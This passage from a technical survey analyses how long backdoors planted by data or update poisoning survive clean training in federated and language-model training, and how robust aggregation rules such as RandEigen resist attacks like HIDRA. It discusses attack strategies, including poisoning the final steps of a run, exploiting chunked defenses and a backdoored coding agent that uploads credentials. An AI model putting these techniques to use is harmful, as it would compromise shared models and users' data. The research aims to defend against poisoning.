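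How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack had a lifespan of 116 rounds. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, it lasted about eight times as long, 943 rounds, after slightly fewer attacked rounds and in the same type of network at almost the same size. Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain that when there are more classes, each honest device has less data related to the backdoor and so does less to erase it.

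### Does GPT-2 show that large models are harder to clean?

An appendix to *Neurotoxin* compares the LSTM with the 120-million-parameter GPT-2. After 40 rounds of attack on each model, the ordinary backdoor stayed much stronger in GPT-2. Zhang, Panda and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large-capacity models, and they warn about what this means for models that others build on.

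One pair of models can't support that conclusion, because GPT-2 and the LSTM differed in architecture and training as well as size. The attack on the LSTM began after 2,000 rounds of training. The attack on GPT-2 began at round 0, when the model already predicted 28.7% of next words correctly, so it must have been pretrained elsewhere. GPT-2 was still adapting to new data during the attack, and its accuracy rose to 30.3%. The LSTM had stopped improving, and its accuracy slipped from 16.7% to 16.5%.

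GPT-2 was also easier to backdoor than the LSTM, so forty rounds may have given it a stronger backdoor. The table above shows how much longer a stronger backdoor can last. A fair test of durability would have to start with equally strong backdoors and give each model the same clean training.

Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) provide a second comparison in *SDBA*. Their attack follows Neurotoxin but confines the backdoor to selected layers. They trained both models, an LSTM with 10 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million, on clean data before attacking, which removes one of the differences. They attacked the LSTM in 100 rounds and GPT-2 in 30. The lifespans below are in rounds.

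| Model | Defense | Success threshold | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 3% | 36 | 118 | 166 |
| GPT-2 | none | 50% | 355 | 391 | 565 |
| LSTM | norm clipping | 50% | not reported | 61 | 107 |
| GPT-2 | norm clipping | 50% | not reported | 423 | 561 |
| LSTM | added noise | 50% | not reported | 25 | 25 |
| GPT-2 | added noise | 50% | not reported | 188 | 380 |

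The first two rows use different thresholds, and the paper is inconsistent about whether a lifespan starts at the beginning or the end of the attack. For the LSTM, it must start at the end, because it would make no sense for a backdoor to disappear 36 rounds into a 100-round attack. For GPT-2, the choice changes the result by at most 30 rounds. In the other rows, which all use one threshold, the backdoors lasted five to fifteen times as long in GPT-2.

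However, a round of honest training moved GPT-2 much less than the LSTM. Choe and colleagues clipped updates to a length of 3.0 for the LSTM and 0.3 for GPT-2, limits they chose to separate honest updates from malicious ones. Under clipping, the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 61 rounds in the LSTM, during which the averaged updates could move the model a total distance of at most 183. It lasted 423 rounds in GPT-2, but the updates could move that model at most 127. By this measure, the backdoor was no more durable in the larger model. The measure is crude, since honest updates may be shorter than the limit and a given distance may mean something different in each model. Still, most of the backdoor's apparent extra durability in GPT-2 could come from smaller updates.

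In both papers, avoiding busy parameters helped little in GPT-2. Without a defense, Neurotoxin more than tripled the backdoor's lifespan in the LSTM but extended it by only 10% in GPT-2. Choe and colleagues think the backdoor lasts in GPT-2 because the model's many parameters keep honest updates from overwriting it. Short honest updates would have the same effect, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

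These lifespans also don't show how long a backdoor planted by one phone would last. In the LSTM and GPT-2 experiments, the attacker controlled a client in at least 30 rounds, usually consecutive ones. A phone that the server picks once every 200 rounds would need 8,000 rounds to take part 40 times, and honest clients' updates would be erasing the backdoor in between.

### A race between planting and erasing

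Seddik and colleagues model that situation as a race between the attacker and the honest trainers. At each step, the model's owner picks one trainer, who is malicious with probability $p$. The attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to plant a working backdoor, and enough consecutive honest steps erase it. What happens if an honest trainer interrupts the attacker before the backdoor works?

In the attacker's best case, an honest step leaves earlier progress intact. Each malicious step then takes $1/p$ steps to arrive on average, and the expected wait is

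$$E_{\text{kept}}=\frac{\tau}{p}$$

In the worst case, any honest step wipes out all progress, so the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row. Let $E_k$ be the expected wait for $k$ in a row. After $k-1$ in a row, the next step either completes the run or sends the attacker back to the start, so $E_k=(E_{k-1}+1)/p$. Working upward from $E_0=0$ gives

$$E_{\text{reset}}=\frac1p+\frac1{p^2}+\dots+\frac1{p^{\tau}}=\frac{1-p^{\tau}}{(1-p)\,p^{\tau}}$$

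If an attack needs 10 malicious steps and each step has a 10% chance of going to a malicious trainer, the attack takes 100 steps on average when honest steps erase no progress, and about 11 billion when any honest step erases all of it. We can therefore predict almost nothing from this model of the attack until we know how much progress an honest step erases.

The evidence from language models suggests that clean training steps don't completely erase the effect of poisoned ones. When Zhang, Panda and colleagues spread 40 attacked rounds over 80, with an honest round after each attacked one, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell only from 17 rounds to 11. In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were scattered among 260 billion tokens, about one per billion. The attack still succeeded, which it would not have done if the clean steps in between had erased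 each document's effect. For that backdoor, whose trigger never appears in clean text, large models were close to the attacker's best case.

Other backdoors probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose that each malicious step adds one unit of progress and each honest step removes a fraction $d$ of what has accumulated. Over a long run, the average progress is

$$m=\frac{p}{(1-p)\,d}$$

With 10% malicious trainers, $m$ reaches 10 units if an honest step erases about 1.1% of the backdoor, but only about one unit if an honest step erases 10%. An attacker in the second case would need a very lucky run of selections. The formula extends the model by Seddik and colleagues and shares its simplifying assumption that every malicious step is equally effective. But it shows that the quantity to measure in models of different sizes is how much of a backdoor one honest step removes.

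Seddik and colleagues tested their theory only on ResNet-18, an image classifier that usually has about 11 million parameters. As the share of honest trainers rose, their results moved from the best case for the attacker toward the worst. But planting this backdoor took only two malicious steps. With 10% malicious trainers, the best-case formula then gives a wait of 20 steps and the worst-case formula gives 110, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks that need many malicious steps. The experiment also included audits that caught some of the malicious updates.

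Once planted, the backdoor in that experiment took 28 consecutive honest steps to erase. With 10% malicious trainers and no audits, it would last 181 steps on average before 28 honest steps occurred in a row. Replanting it would take another 10 steps if progress is kept or 100 if it resets, so the backdoor would work between 64% and 95% of the time. With 1% malicious trainers, it would work between 0.3% and 25% of the time. Erasure by honest trainers is therefore a weak defense on its own unless malicious trainers are a small minority.

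Audits helped much more. With half the trainers malicious, checking 10% of the steps and giving less work to trainers caught cheating cut the attack's final success rate from 99.5% to 7.2%. But the auditor has to know what data a trainer used, and federated learning is designed to keep that data private. The setup also leaves out averaging, because each trainer works alone on the shared model.

### Clean training in larger language models

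Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early source for the idea that backdoors persist more in larger language models. They planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and safety training often failed to remove them. Souly and colleagues summarize the result as greater persistence in large models, but point out that the backdoors were not planted during pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues raise the same objection and add that fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data may not be a realistic attack.

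Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of five sizes of model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. A backdoor that makes the model output gibberish survived this training, and in some models it still worked on every triggered prompt. A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests did not survive. The researchers contrast this with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors persisted through safety training, and suggest that their own models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behavior.

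The researchers found that model size mattered in only one of four attacks, a backdoor that makes the model repeat its private instructions. The backdoor worked slightly worse than a handwritten prompt asking for the same thing in the smallest model, and better in the larger ones. It may not have lasted longer in the larger models, though, because they may have learned it better and forgotten it just as fast. Most of the attacks only work in conversation, so the researchers could not measure them properly before the models had learned to chat.

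Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from backdoors that worked every time. In each of three programming agents, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then ran 3,000 clean updates of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. In the table, compatibility measures how far the clean gradient points in the direction of the backdoor's gradient. A negative value means clean training should weaken the backdoor.

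| Parameters | Compatibility before clean training | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning | Success after fine-tuning, earlier data split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% | 7% | 49% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% | 8% | not reported |

Backdoor persistence shows no steady trend with model size. The middle model kept the most of its backdoor, and the largest kept about as little as the smallest. Each rate comes from 100 test prompts, so the difference between 7% and 8% is too small to be meaningful. In an earlier experiment, where the data for planting, cleaning and testing partly overlapped, the 3-billion-parameter model kept more of the backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one. Changing the data had a larger effect than going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters.

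Compatibility predicted backdoor survival better than model size did. The three models rank in the same order on compatibility and on success after fine-tuning. With only three models, that match could be chance, but Zhan and colleagues also varied compatibility and backdoor strength separately in the 7-billion-parameter model. When compatibility was nearly constant, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate and the strongest kept up to 95%. When strength was nearly constant, backdoors with higher compatibility generally survived better.

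The 30-billion-parameter model is an imperfect test of size because it belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. Planting the backdoor also damaged the model, reducing the number of programming tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. The experiment is still the best evidence against a simple rule that bigger models keep backdoors longer, because all three models began with the same backdoor success rate and went through the same number of clean updates.

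In smaller models, how long a backdoor lasts also depends on the type of attack. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to zero in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with about a billion. Another attack, BadEdit, persisted better as models grew, but its success rates were only about 48% to 54%. A size trend found with one attack may therefore not appear with another.

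### Rounds, gradient steps and clean tokens

Whether a longer run removes a backdoor depends on what "longer" means. Federated studies count rounds, fine-tuning studies count gradient steps, and pretraining studies often count tokens, so a run that is long by one measure can be short by another.

Suppose 20 nodes each take 100 local steps per round, with a million tokens per step. After 50 rounds they have processed 100 billion tokens, but the shared model has gone through only 5,000 successive steps. A single trainer with the same batch size would need 100,000 steps to process that much text. If erasing a backdoor depends on the amount of clean text, the two runs should erase it about equally well. If it depends on the number of successive steps, the federated run erases far less, and adding nodes doesn't help.

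No experiment has separated these possibilities in a large model, but there is evidence that neither steps nor tokens are enough on their own. Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 recorded programming sessions for clean fine-tuning, so 3,000 updates with batches of eight went through them almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on the same sessions lowered the backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. They then ran two separate continuations from a point near the end of that run. The success rate stayed at 16% through 800 updates on the old sessions but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones.

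A model that already fits its training data gets only small gradients from it, which is probably why further steps on that data barely disturb the backdoor. The comparison is confounded, because the new sessions were failed attempts at the tasks and the branch trained on them ran for longer. Still, it suggests measuring how long a backdoor lasts by counting only new clean tokens. Pretraining normally uses mostly new text, which may make it better at erasing backdoors than repeated passes over a small fine-tuning dataset.

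The learning rate also matters, because it sets how far each step moves the model. Zhan and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.00005 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning started at 0.0000005, a hundredth of that, and ran for a twentieth as many steps. Summed over all steps, the rates come to 0.15 for fine-tuning and at most 0.000075 for reinforcement learning, a ratio of at least 2,000. This difference may be why reinforcement learning left the backdoor almost untouched. But Zhan and colleagues don't identify the mechanism, and in one test the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rose from 6% to 12%, which small steps alone wouldn't explain.

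How much a long run weakens a backdoor also depends on the shape of the decline. If a backdoor loses half its strength every 11 rounds, about a thousandth of it remains after 110 rounds. If its strength instead falls with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, extending training from 1,000 to 10,000 steps removes no more than extending it from 100 to 1,000 did. A very long run therefore reliably removes the backdoor in the first case but works slowly in the second. Souly and colleagues observed a slow decline whose speed varied with how the poison was arranged, so neither shape can be assumed.

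### Poison near the end of a run

All of this concerns clean training after the poison stops. An attacker who poisons the end of a run leaves little clean training afterward, but late examples usually move the model less because developers lower the learning rate as training goes on. Suppose the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero. When a fraction $x$ of the steps remains, the rate is $x$ times the peak, and the remaining steps account for $x^2$ of the run's summed learning rate.

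| Steps completed | Learning rate, relative to peak | Share of summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% |

A poisoned example seen 90% of the way through training has roughly a tenth of the effect it would have had at the start, but the remaining clean training has only a hundredth of the power to erase it. Lowering the learning rate therefore protects late poison more than it weakens it, until the steps become too small to plant a backdoor. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes that planting and erasing depend on the learning rate in the same simple way.

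An attacker who knew when an untrusted run would end could wait and poison only the final steps, leaving no honest steps afterward to erase the backdoor. Seddik and colleagues assume that the trainers don't know when the run will end. In their setup, the owner can keep this secret by handing out one step at a time. Secrecy is harder when nodes train for many steps on their own, because they need to know the learning rate and can infer from a falling rate that the end is near.

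An organizer could instead finish the run on trusted machines with clean data. To erase much of the backdoor, the learning rate has to be high enough to change the weights substantially, and the data should be new to the model. The same applies to post-training, which adds clean steps after the attacker's last chance to poison pretraining. A short stage at a very low learning rate may leave the backdoor almost intact.

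## Do updates with billions of coordinates favor the attacker or the defender?

An update to a model with 7 billion parameters has thousands of times as many coordinates as the updates in most federated poisoning experiments. An attacker could add an error to each coordinate that is too small to notice on its own, and these errors could add up to a large one. But more coordinates also give the server more information about which updates differ from the rest. Which effect is larger depends on the aggregation rule and on how honest updates vary, which can't be determined from the parameter count alone.

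### The largest error an attacker can force

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients is malicious, and let $H$ be the set of honest ones. A natural measure of the attackers' influence is the distance between the server's aggregate $f$ and the mean of the honest updates:

$$\text{error}=\left\lVert f(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K)-\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H}\Delta_k\right\rVert_2$$

Plain averaging puts no limit on this error. A robust rule limits it, but only to a multiple of how much honest updates differ from one another, because attackers can always send updates that fall within that variation. Let $\sigma$ be the largest standard deviation of honest updates in any one direction, and $d$ the number of coordinates.

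The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately. In coordinate $j$, where honest values have standard deviation $\sigma_j$, attackers can cause an error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma_j$. Even honest data could have a share $\varepsilon$ of its values at a distance of $\sigma_j/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the mean, so no rule can tell whether such values are genuine. Including or excluding them moves the mean by $\varepsilon$ times that distance. Across coordinates, the squared errors add up:

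$$\text{error}\approx\sqrt{\varepsilon\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma$$

Papers usually quote the bound on the right-hand side. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can't improve on this bound in the worst case.

Stronger rules look at all coordinates together. Suppose the attackers all send updates that lie a distance $z$ from the honest mean in the same direction. They shift the overall mean by $\varepsilon z$, but they also raise the variance in that direction by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2$. If the server accepts no variance above a limit $\xi$, then

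$$\varepsilon z\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,\xi}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

A strong rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes or down-weights the updates farthest out along it, and repeats until the variance falls below a limit $\xi$. This limit only has to be a fixed multiple of $\sigma^2$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ for any number of coordinates.

The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for an update with 1 million coordinates, 2,000 for a LoRA adapter with 4 million, and about 84,000 for a full update to a 7-billion-parameter model. This could mean that an attacker facing the median can do 84 times as much damage to the 7-billion-parameter model as to the one with 1 million coordinates.

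### Why parameter count is the wrong measure

That reading assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same as the model grows and that honest updates vary equally in every direction. Neither has to be true. The middle expression in the coordinate-wise formula doesn't contain $d$ at all. It depends on the total variance

$$V=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2$$

which is the average squared distance of an honest update from the honest mean. If the server clips every update to length $M$, then $V$ can't exceed $M^2$, and the error is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,M$ with a million coordinates or with 7 billion. In the SDBA experiments, this ceiling was ten times lower for GPT-2 than for the much smaller LSTM.

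The effective dimension is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction:

$$r=\frac{V}{\sigma^2}$$

It equals $d$ if honest updates vary equally in all directions, and it is close to 1 if they vary along a single line. Leaving out constants, the errors become

$$\text{coordinate-wise: }\sqrt{\varepsilon V}\qquad\qquad\text{strong: }\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon V}{r}}$$

With 1% malicious clients and $V=1$, the first is 0.1 whatever the effective dimension $r$. The second is 0.01 if $r$ is 100 and 0.001 if $r$ is 10,000. So for a given total variance, a higher effective dimension doesn't help an attacker against the median and hurts one against a strong rule. The factor of 84,000 is the most a server could lose by choosing the weaker rule, but it doesn't measure how much stronger attackers become as models grow.

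The total variance could still rise with model size. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, random noise in a client's update shrinks as the client trains on more examples. If the noise is equally large in every coordinate and each client has $n$ examples, the coordinate-wise error for a model with $d$ parameters is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d/n}$, so it stays constant when $n$ grows in proportion to $d$. However, more data reduces only this sampling noise and doesn't remove lasting differences between clients, such as different languages or subjects.

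What we'd need, then, is the effective dimension of real updates to language models. The experiments below report errors and accuracy but not $r$, so it is an open question whether a 7-billion-parameter model has an effective dimension in the tens or in the millions. It would be cheap to estimate. Take four honest updates from one round, subtract the second from the first and the fourth from the third, and compute the cosine similarity of the two differences. Over many such groups, the average squared cosine is roughly $1/s$, where

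$$s=\frac{V^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)},\qquad \sqrt{s}\le r\le s$$

and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of honest updates. A typical cosine of 0.1 would put the effective dimension between 10 and 100, and one of 0.01 would put it between 100 and 10,000.

### HIDRA

Strong rules are hard to use in practice because finding the direction of largest variance takes a lot of computation. The standard method computes the covariance of every pair of coordinates, which is about $5\times10^{19}$ numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even with 10,000 coordinates, it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core, according to Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. Earlier implementations therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and applied the strong rule to each chunk.

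In their attack, HIDRA, the malicious clients push against the honest mean in each chunk as far as the rule allows. This produces an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in every chunk, and since there are $d/1{,}000$ chunks, the total error is again proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. The errors that Choudhary and colleagues measured matched this prediction almost exactly.

The attack was tested on small image classifiers with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. There were 100 clients with similar data, and 20 of them were malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost under a strong rule called Filtering.

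| Dataset | Parameters | Attackers know every update | Attackers know only their own updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

In several runs, accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points. A second strong rule, No-Regret, did just as badly on the first two datasets and was too slow to run on the third. Smaller groups of attackers could also do serious damage. With 5% of clients malicious, the same share as one hostile node among 20, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell by 74 points. That is slightly more than the loss reported with 20%, so individual runs must vary by at least a few points. On CIFAR-10, making 10% of clients malicious reduced accuracy by a little over 20 points.

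All of these models are far smaller than a language model, and how the results extrapolate to that size depends on how the server sets its variance limit. In these experiments, every chunk had the same fixed limit. With that limit, the formula that Choudhary and colleagues derive allows an error of about 0.13 for the CIFAR-10 network and 8.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Clipped GPT-2 updates in the SDBA experiments were no longer than 0.3, so an error of 8.6 would be much larger than the updates themselves.

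A competent operator wouldn't use that limit on a language model, though. If the server instead fits the limit to the variance in each chunk, the total error is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon V}$, because the largest variances of all the chunks add up to at most $V$. Choudhary and colleagues are right that fitted limits don't restore the strong guarantee. But the error is then roughly what the median would give, and it grows with the total variance rather than with the number of chunks.

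### Can a server avoid the chunks?

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for chunks with a rule called RandEigen. The rule multiplies each update by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few thousand numbers or fewer while roughly preserving distances between updates. It then repeatedly finds the direction of largest variance among these short vectors and discards outliers at random, favoring the most extreme for removal. It stops when the largest variance stops falling, so it needs no limit set in advance, and averages the remaining clients' original updates.

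RandEigen's running time is nearly proportional to the number of clients times the number of coordinates. It was about 15 times faster than Filtering with 1,000 coordinates and over 300 times faster with around 9,000. Theorists had proposed rules that needed similarly little computation in 2019, but Choudhary and colleagues knew of no efficient way to run one of them on long vectors, and another required extra information about the attack.

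The largest model Lee and colleagues tested was BERT, with about 134 million parameters, which 20 clients fine-tuned to classify film reviews. When 20% of clients ran HIDRA, accuracy was 44% with Filtering, 47% with No-Regret and 45% with no defense, about the same as guessing. With RandEigen it was 92.7%, as good as without an attack. On MNIST, RandEigen kept accuracy at 93.4%, while the chunked rules got about 10%.

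These results are impressive, but HIDRA was an easy test for RandEigen because the attack aims just below a fixed variance limit, which RandEigen doesn't have. An attacker who knew about the new stopping rule might do better, but these experiments didn't include such an attacker.

The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. It applies when at most a twelfth of the clients are malicious and limits the expected error to

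$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right)\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ comes from the clean updates. This doesn't contain $d$, but oddly it gets worse as attackers become rarer. With 1% malicious clients it is about $900\,\sigma$. The coordinate-wise bound, $\sqrt{\varepsilon r}\,\sigma$, is lower than that unless the effective dimension is above roughly 80 million (leaving out that bound's constant). For a 4-million-parameter adapter, the median therefore has the better guarantee on paper, even though RandEigen would probably do better in practice.

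Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use random projection to speed up existing rules that compare whole updates, such as Krum. The server computes each client's weight from the shortened updates and applies the weights to the original ones. This doesn't work for the median or the trimmed mean, because the projection mixes the coordinates together. With $K$ clients, the shortened updates need about

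$$k\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2}\left(K+2\ln\frac{2}{q}\right)$$

numbers each, where $\gamma$ is the tolerated distortion of squared lengths and $q$ is the chance of failure. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs no longer vectors than one with 7 million.

Projection multiplies the bound on the squared error by $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. At Zuo and colleagues' default of 4,096 numbers for 50 clients, with a 1% chance of failure, this factor is about 3, though they describe the speedup as almost free. At 1,024 numbers the guarantee no longer applies, but accuracy in their experiments hardly changed. Projection cut Krum's time per round on CIFAR-10 from about 8 seconds to 0.07. The largest drop in accuracy was with a rule called Bulyan, from 51% to 44% in one setting with very uneven data.

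Much of that speedup probably comes from the programming rather than the method. With their default settings, the projection takes 512 multiplications for each coordinate of each update. Directly computing all 1,225 distances between 50 updates takes about 25 by the same measure. Random projection should clearly save computation with thousands of clients, such as phones, but a group of 20 or 50 organizations may not need it.

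Another approach is to split the update by layer. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) apply Krum and two similar rules to each layer separately, clip long updates, and compare updates by direction instead of distance. They argue that this tightens Krum's guarantee, which bounds the angle between the aggregate and the true gradient by an amount that grows with $\sqrt d$, because $d$ becomes the size of the largest layer instead of the whole model. The largest matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 131 million parameters, so treating each matrix as a layer would improve the bound by a factor of about 7.

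This differs from HIDRA, where splitting caused the trouble, because the rules are different. In Zuo and colleagues' framework, the squared error of a rule like Krum is at most a multiple of the squared distance between honest updates, which averages $2V$. The squared distances in the separate layers add up to the overall squared distance, so splitting doesn't weaken this bound. A strong rule has a better bound, but loses it when the update is split.

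The experiments give only modest support for layer-wise aggregation. García-Márquez and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 16 points, but these come from combining it with a new distance measure. The clearest case is Krum with no attackers on unevenly distributed photos of faces, where accuracy was 72% with the original rule, 71% with layer-wise aggregation alone, 87% with the new distance alone and 89% with both. The attackers in their tests only trained on randomly relabeled data and sometimes scaled up the resulting updates, which is a much weaker attack than HIDRA.

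### A filter on language models

The largest language model in these tests, a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters, comes from a study of a different problem, watermarking. In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025), some of the 30 clients fine-tuned the model on text that contained a watermark, a statistical pattern that reveals which model generated the text. The server tried to remove the watermark's influence with RandEigen. The study also tested smaller versions of Pythia, down to 70 million parameters.

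When two of the 30 clients trained the 160-million-parameter model on watermarked text, RandEigen kept only 3.5% of their updates in an average layer, and the watermark was no longer detectable. But about half the updates it removed came from clients without a watermark. When all clients trained on unwatermarked generated text, it still removed more than a third of their updates. When two clients used generated text and the rest used natural text, it removed nearly all of the two clients' updates, even with a type of watermark that left no detectable trace in the trained model.

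RandEigen was evidently reacting to an unusual source of text, not just to the watermark. It might treat an honest client with text in a rare language the same way. The error on held-out text rose by only 0.34% at most, but the clean clients in this study all had similar data.

Huang and colleagues also split the update when they ran RandEigen. They processed each layer separately and still had to divide large layers, such as the word embeddings of the 70-million-parameter model, into 8 or 16 pieces to fit them on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A likely reason is the random matrix, which would take up around 175 gigabytes for an embedding layer with about 26 million parameters if stored all at once. This split is much coarser than in the chunked rules. Splitting into a few hundred pieces increases the error by a factor of up to about 17, while chunks of 1,000 coordinates would increase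 it by a factor of up to 640 in a model with 410 million parameters.

| Method | Study | Largest model tested | Clients | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rules in chunks | Choudhary and colleagues | image classifier, 1.7 million parameters | 100 | HIDRA |
| RandEigen | Lee and colleagues | BERT, about 134 million | 20 | HIDRA and a backdoor |
| RandEigen by layer | Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million | 30 | none; watermarked text |
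| Random projection | Zuo and colleagues | VGG16, an image classifier, 15 to 138 million depending on the version | 50 | four untargeted attacks |
| Layer-wise aggregation | García-Márquez and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, about 5 million (usual size) | 200 to 1,800 in most tests | random labels |

### What changes with 20 clients

A group that trains a language model together may have only a few dozen members, which removes most of the computational problem. Twenty updates span at most 20 dimensions, however many coordinates they have, and the direction of largest variance lies within that span. The server can find it from a 20-by-20 table of dot products between updates, without building the enormous covariance matrix.

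For 7-billion-parameter updates, the table takes about 1.5 trillion multiplications. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, that is as much arithmetic as training the model on 70 tokens. The server can also avoid holding the full updates in memory by computing dot products for one piece of the model at a time and adding them up, because the dot product of two long vectors is the sum of the dot products of their pieces. It then makes a single decision about each client's whole update. HIDRA depends on the server making separate decisions for separate chunks, which the server has no computational reason to do when there are few clients.

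Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental, because a strong rule that ran fast could also be used to find the direction of largest variance quickly. But they note that approximate methods can find that direction in time proportional to $K^2d$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $d$ the number of coordinates. In their experiments, with 100 clients and 1.7 million coordinates, that is about 17 billion operations, compared with $5\times10^{18}$ for the method whose running time grows with $d^3$. The argument is much more persuasive for systems that merge thousands of updates per round, where $K^2$ is far larger.

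Having few clients also imposes a statistical limit that faster computers can't remove. The updates of $|H|$ honest clients vary around their mean in at most $|H|-1$ directions. The largest variance the server can measure along any one direction is therefore at least $V/(|H|-1)$, and the measured effective dimension is at most $|H|-1$. The strong rule's advantage over the median is the square root of the effective dimension, so it is at most about 4 with 19 honest nodes and about 9 with the 80 honest clients in the HIDRA experiments. The factor of 84,000 would require billions of honest clients.

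If the true effective dimension is far above the number of clients, the deviations of honest updates from their mean are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every client is an outlier in its own direction. This makes a lone attacker harder to detect, because an update of ordinary length looks like everyone else's whatever direction the attacker chooses. But it makes several attackers who push in the same direction easier to detect, because honest deviations almost never line up.

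How much can that single attacker achieve in a round? Even without an attack, the average of $K$ updates differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{V/K}$, simply because the clients have limited samples of data. Zhu and colleagues include this kind of error as a separate term in their bounds. Dividing the coordinate-wise attack error by it gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon V}}{\sqrt{V/K}}=\sqrt{\varepsilon K}$$

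which is the square root of the number of attackers. One attacker can thus cause about as much error in a round as ordinary chance does, in a model of any size. But random errors point in a different direction each time and partly cancel out, while the attacker can push the same way in every round. After 100 rounds, the random errors add up to about 10 times their size in one round, and the attacker's to as much as 100 times, unless honest training undoes some of the damage.

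### What adapters remove and what they leave

LoRA adapters remove most of the computational difficulty, even with many clients. A rank-8 adapter on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 1,600 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model. Twenty such adapters take up about 0.3 gigabytes. RandEigen's random matrix would need around 26 gigabytes, which fits on one modern processor, so the server could apply RandEigen to the whole adapter at once.

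Training only an adapter reduces $\sqrt d$ in the worst-case formula from 84,000 to 2,000, but the practical gain may be small. If honest updates to the full model already vary along only a few hundred directions, confining them to an adapter may barely change the effective dimension. With 20 clients, the measured effective dimension can't exceed 19 in either case. Total variance depends on how far clients move their parameters, so adapter updates can have as much variance as full updates despite having far fewer coordinates.

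Adapters also make the error harder to interpret. The layer uses the product $BA$, so doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ changes nothing in the model, but the same error in $A$ then has twice the effect. Limiting the error in the adapter's coordinates therefore doesn't limit the change in the model's behavior to the same degree. Clients that start each round from the same adapter will usually keep $A$ and $B$ at similar scales, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

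Adapters are large enough to hold a backdoor. The federated attacks on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, including those against Krum and other defenses, all worked through adapters. The error bounds don't address whether an adapter leaves an attacker fewer rarely changed parameters in which to hide a lasting backdoor.

Measuring only the length of the error doesn't show whether a backdoor will work. An untargeted attack like HIDRA needs a large error because it has to cancel the honest update. A backdoor may need only a short push in the right direction, repeated over many rounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could reach its goal without biasing any single step by much. In their BERT experiments, a backdoor's success rate fell from 100% under plain averaging to 9% with Filtering and 7% with either No-Regret or RandEigen. The chunks that let HIDRA through made almost no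 difference to the backdoor, which produced conspicuous updates and wasn't designed to exploit the chunks.

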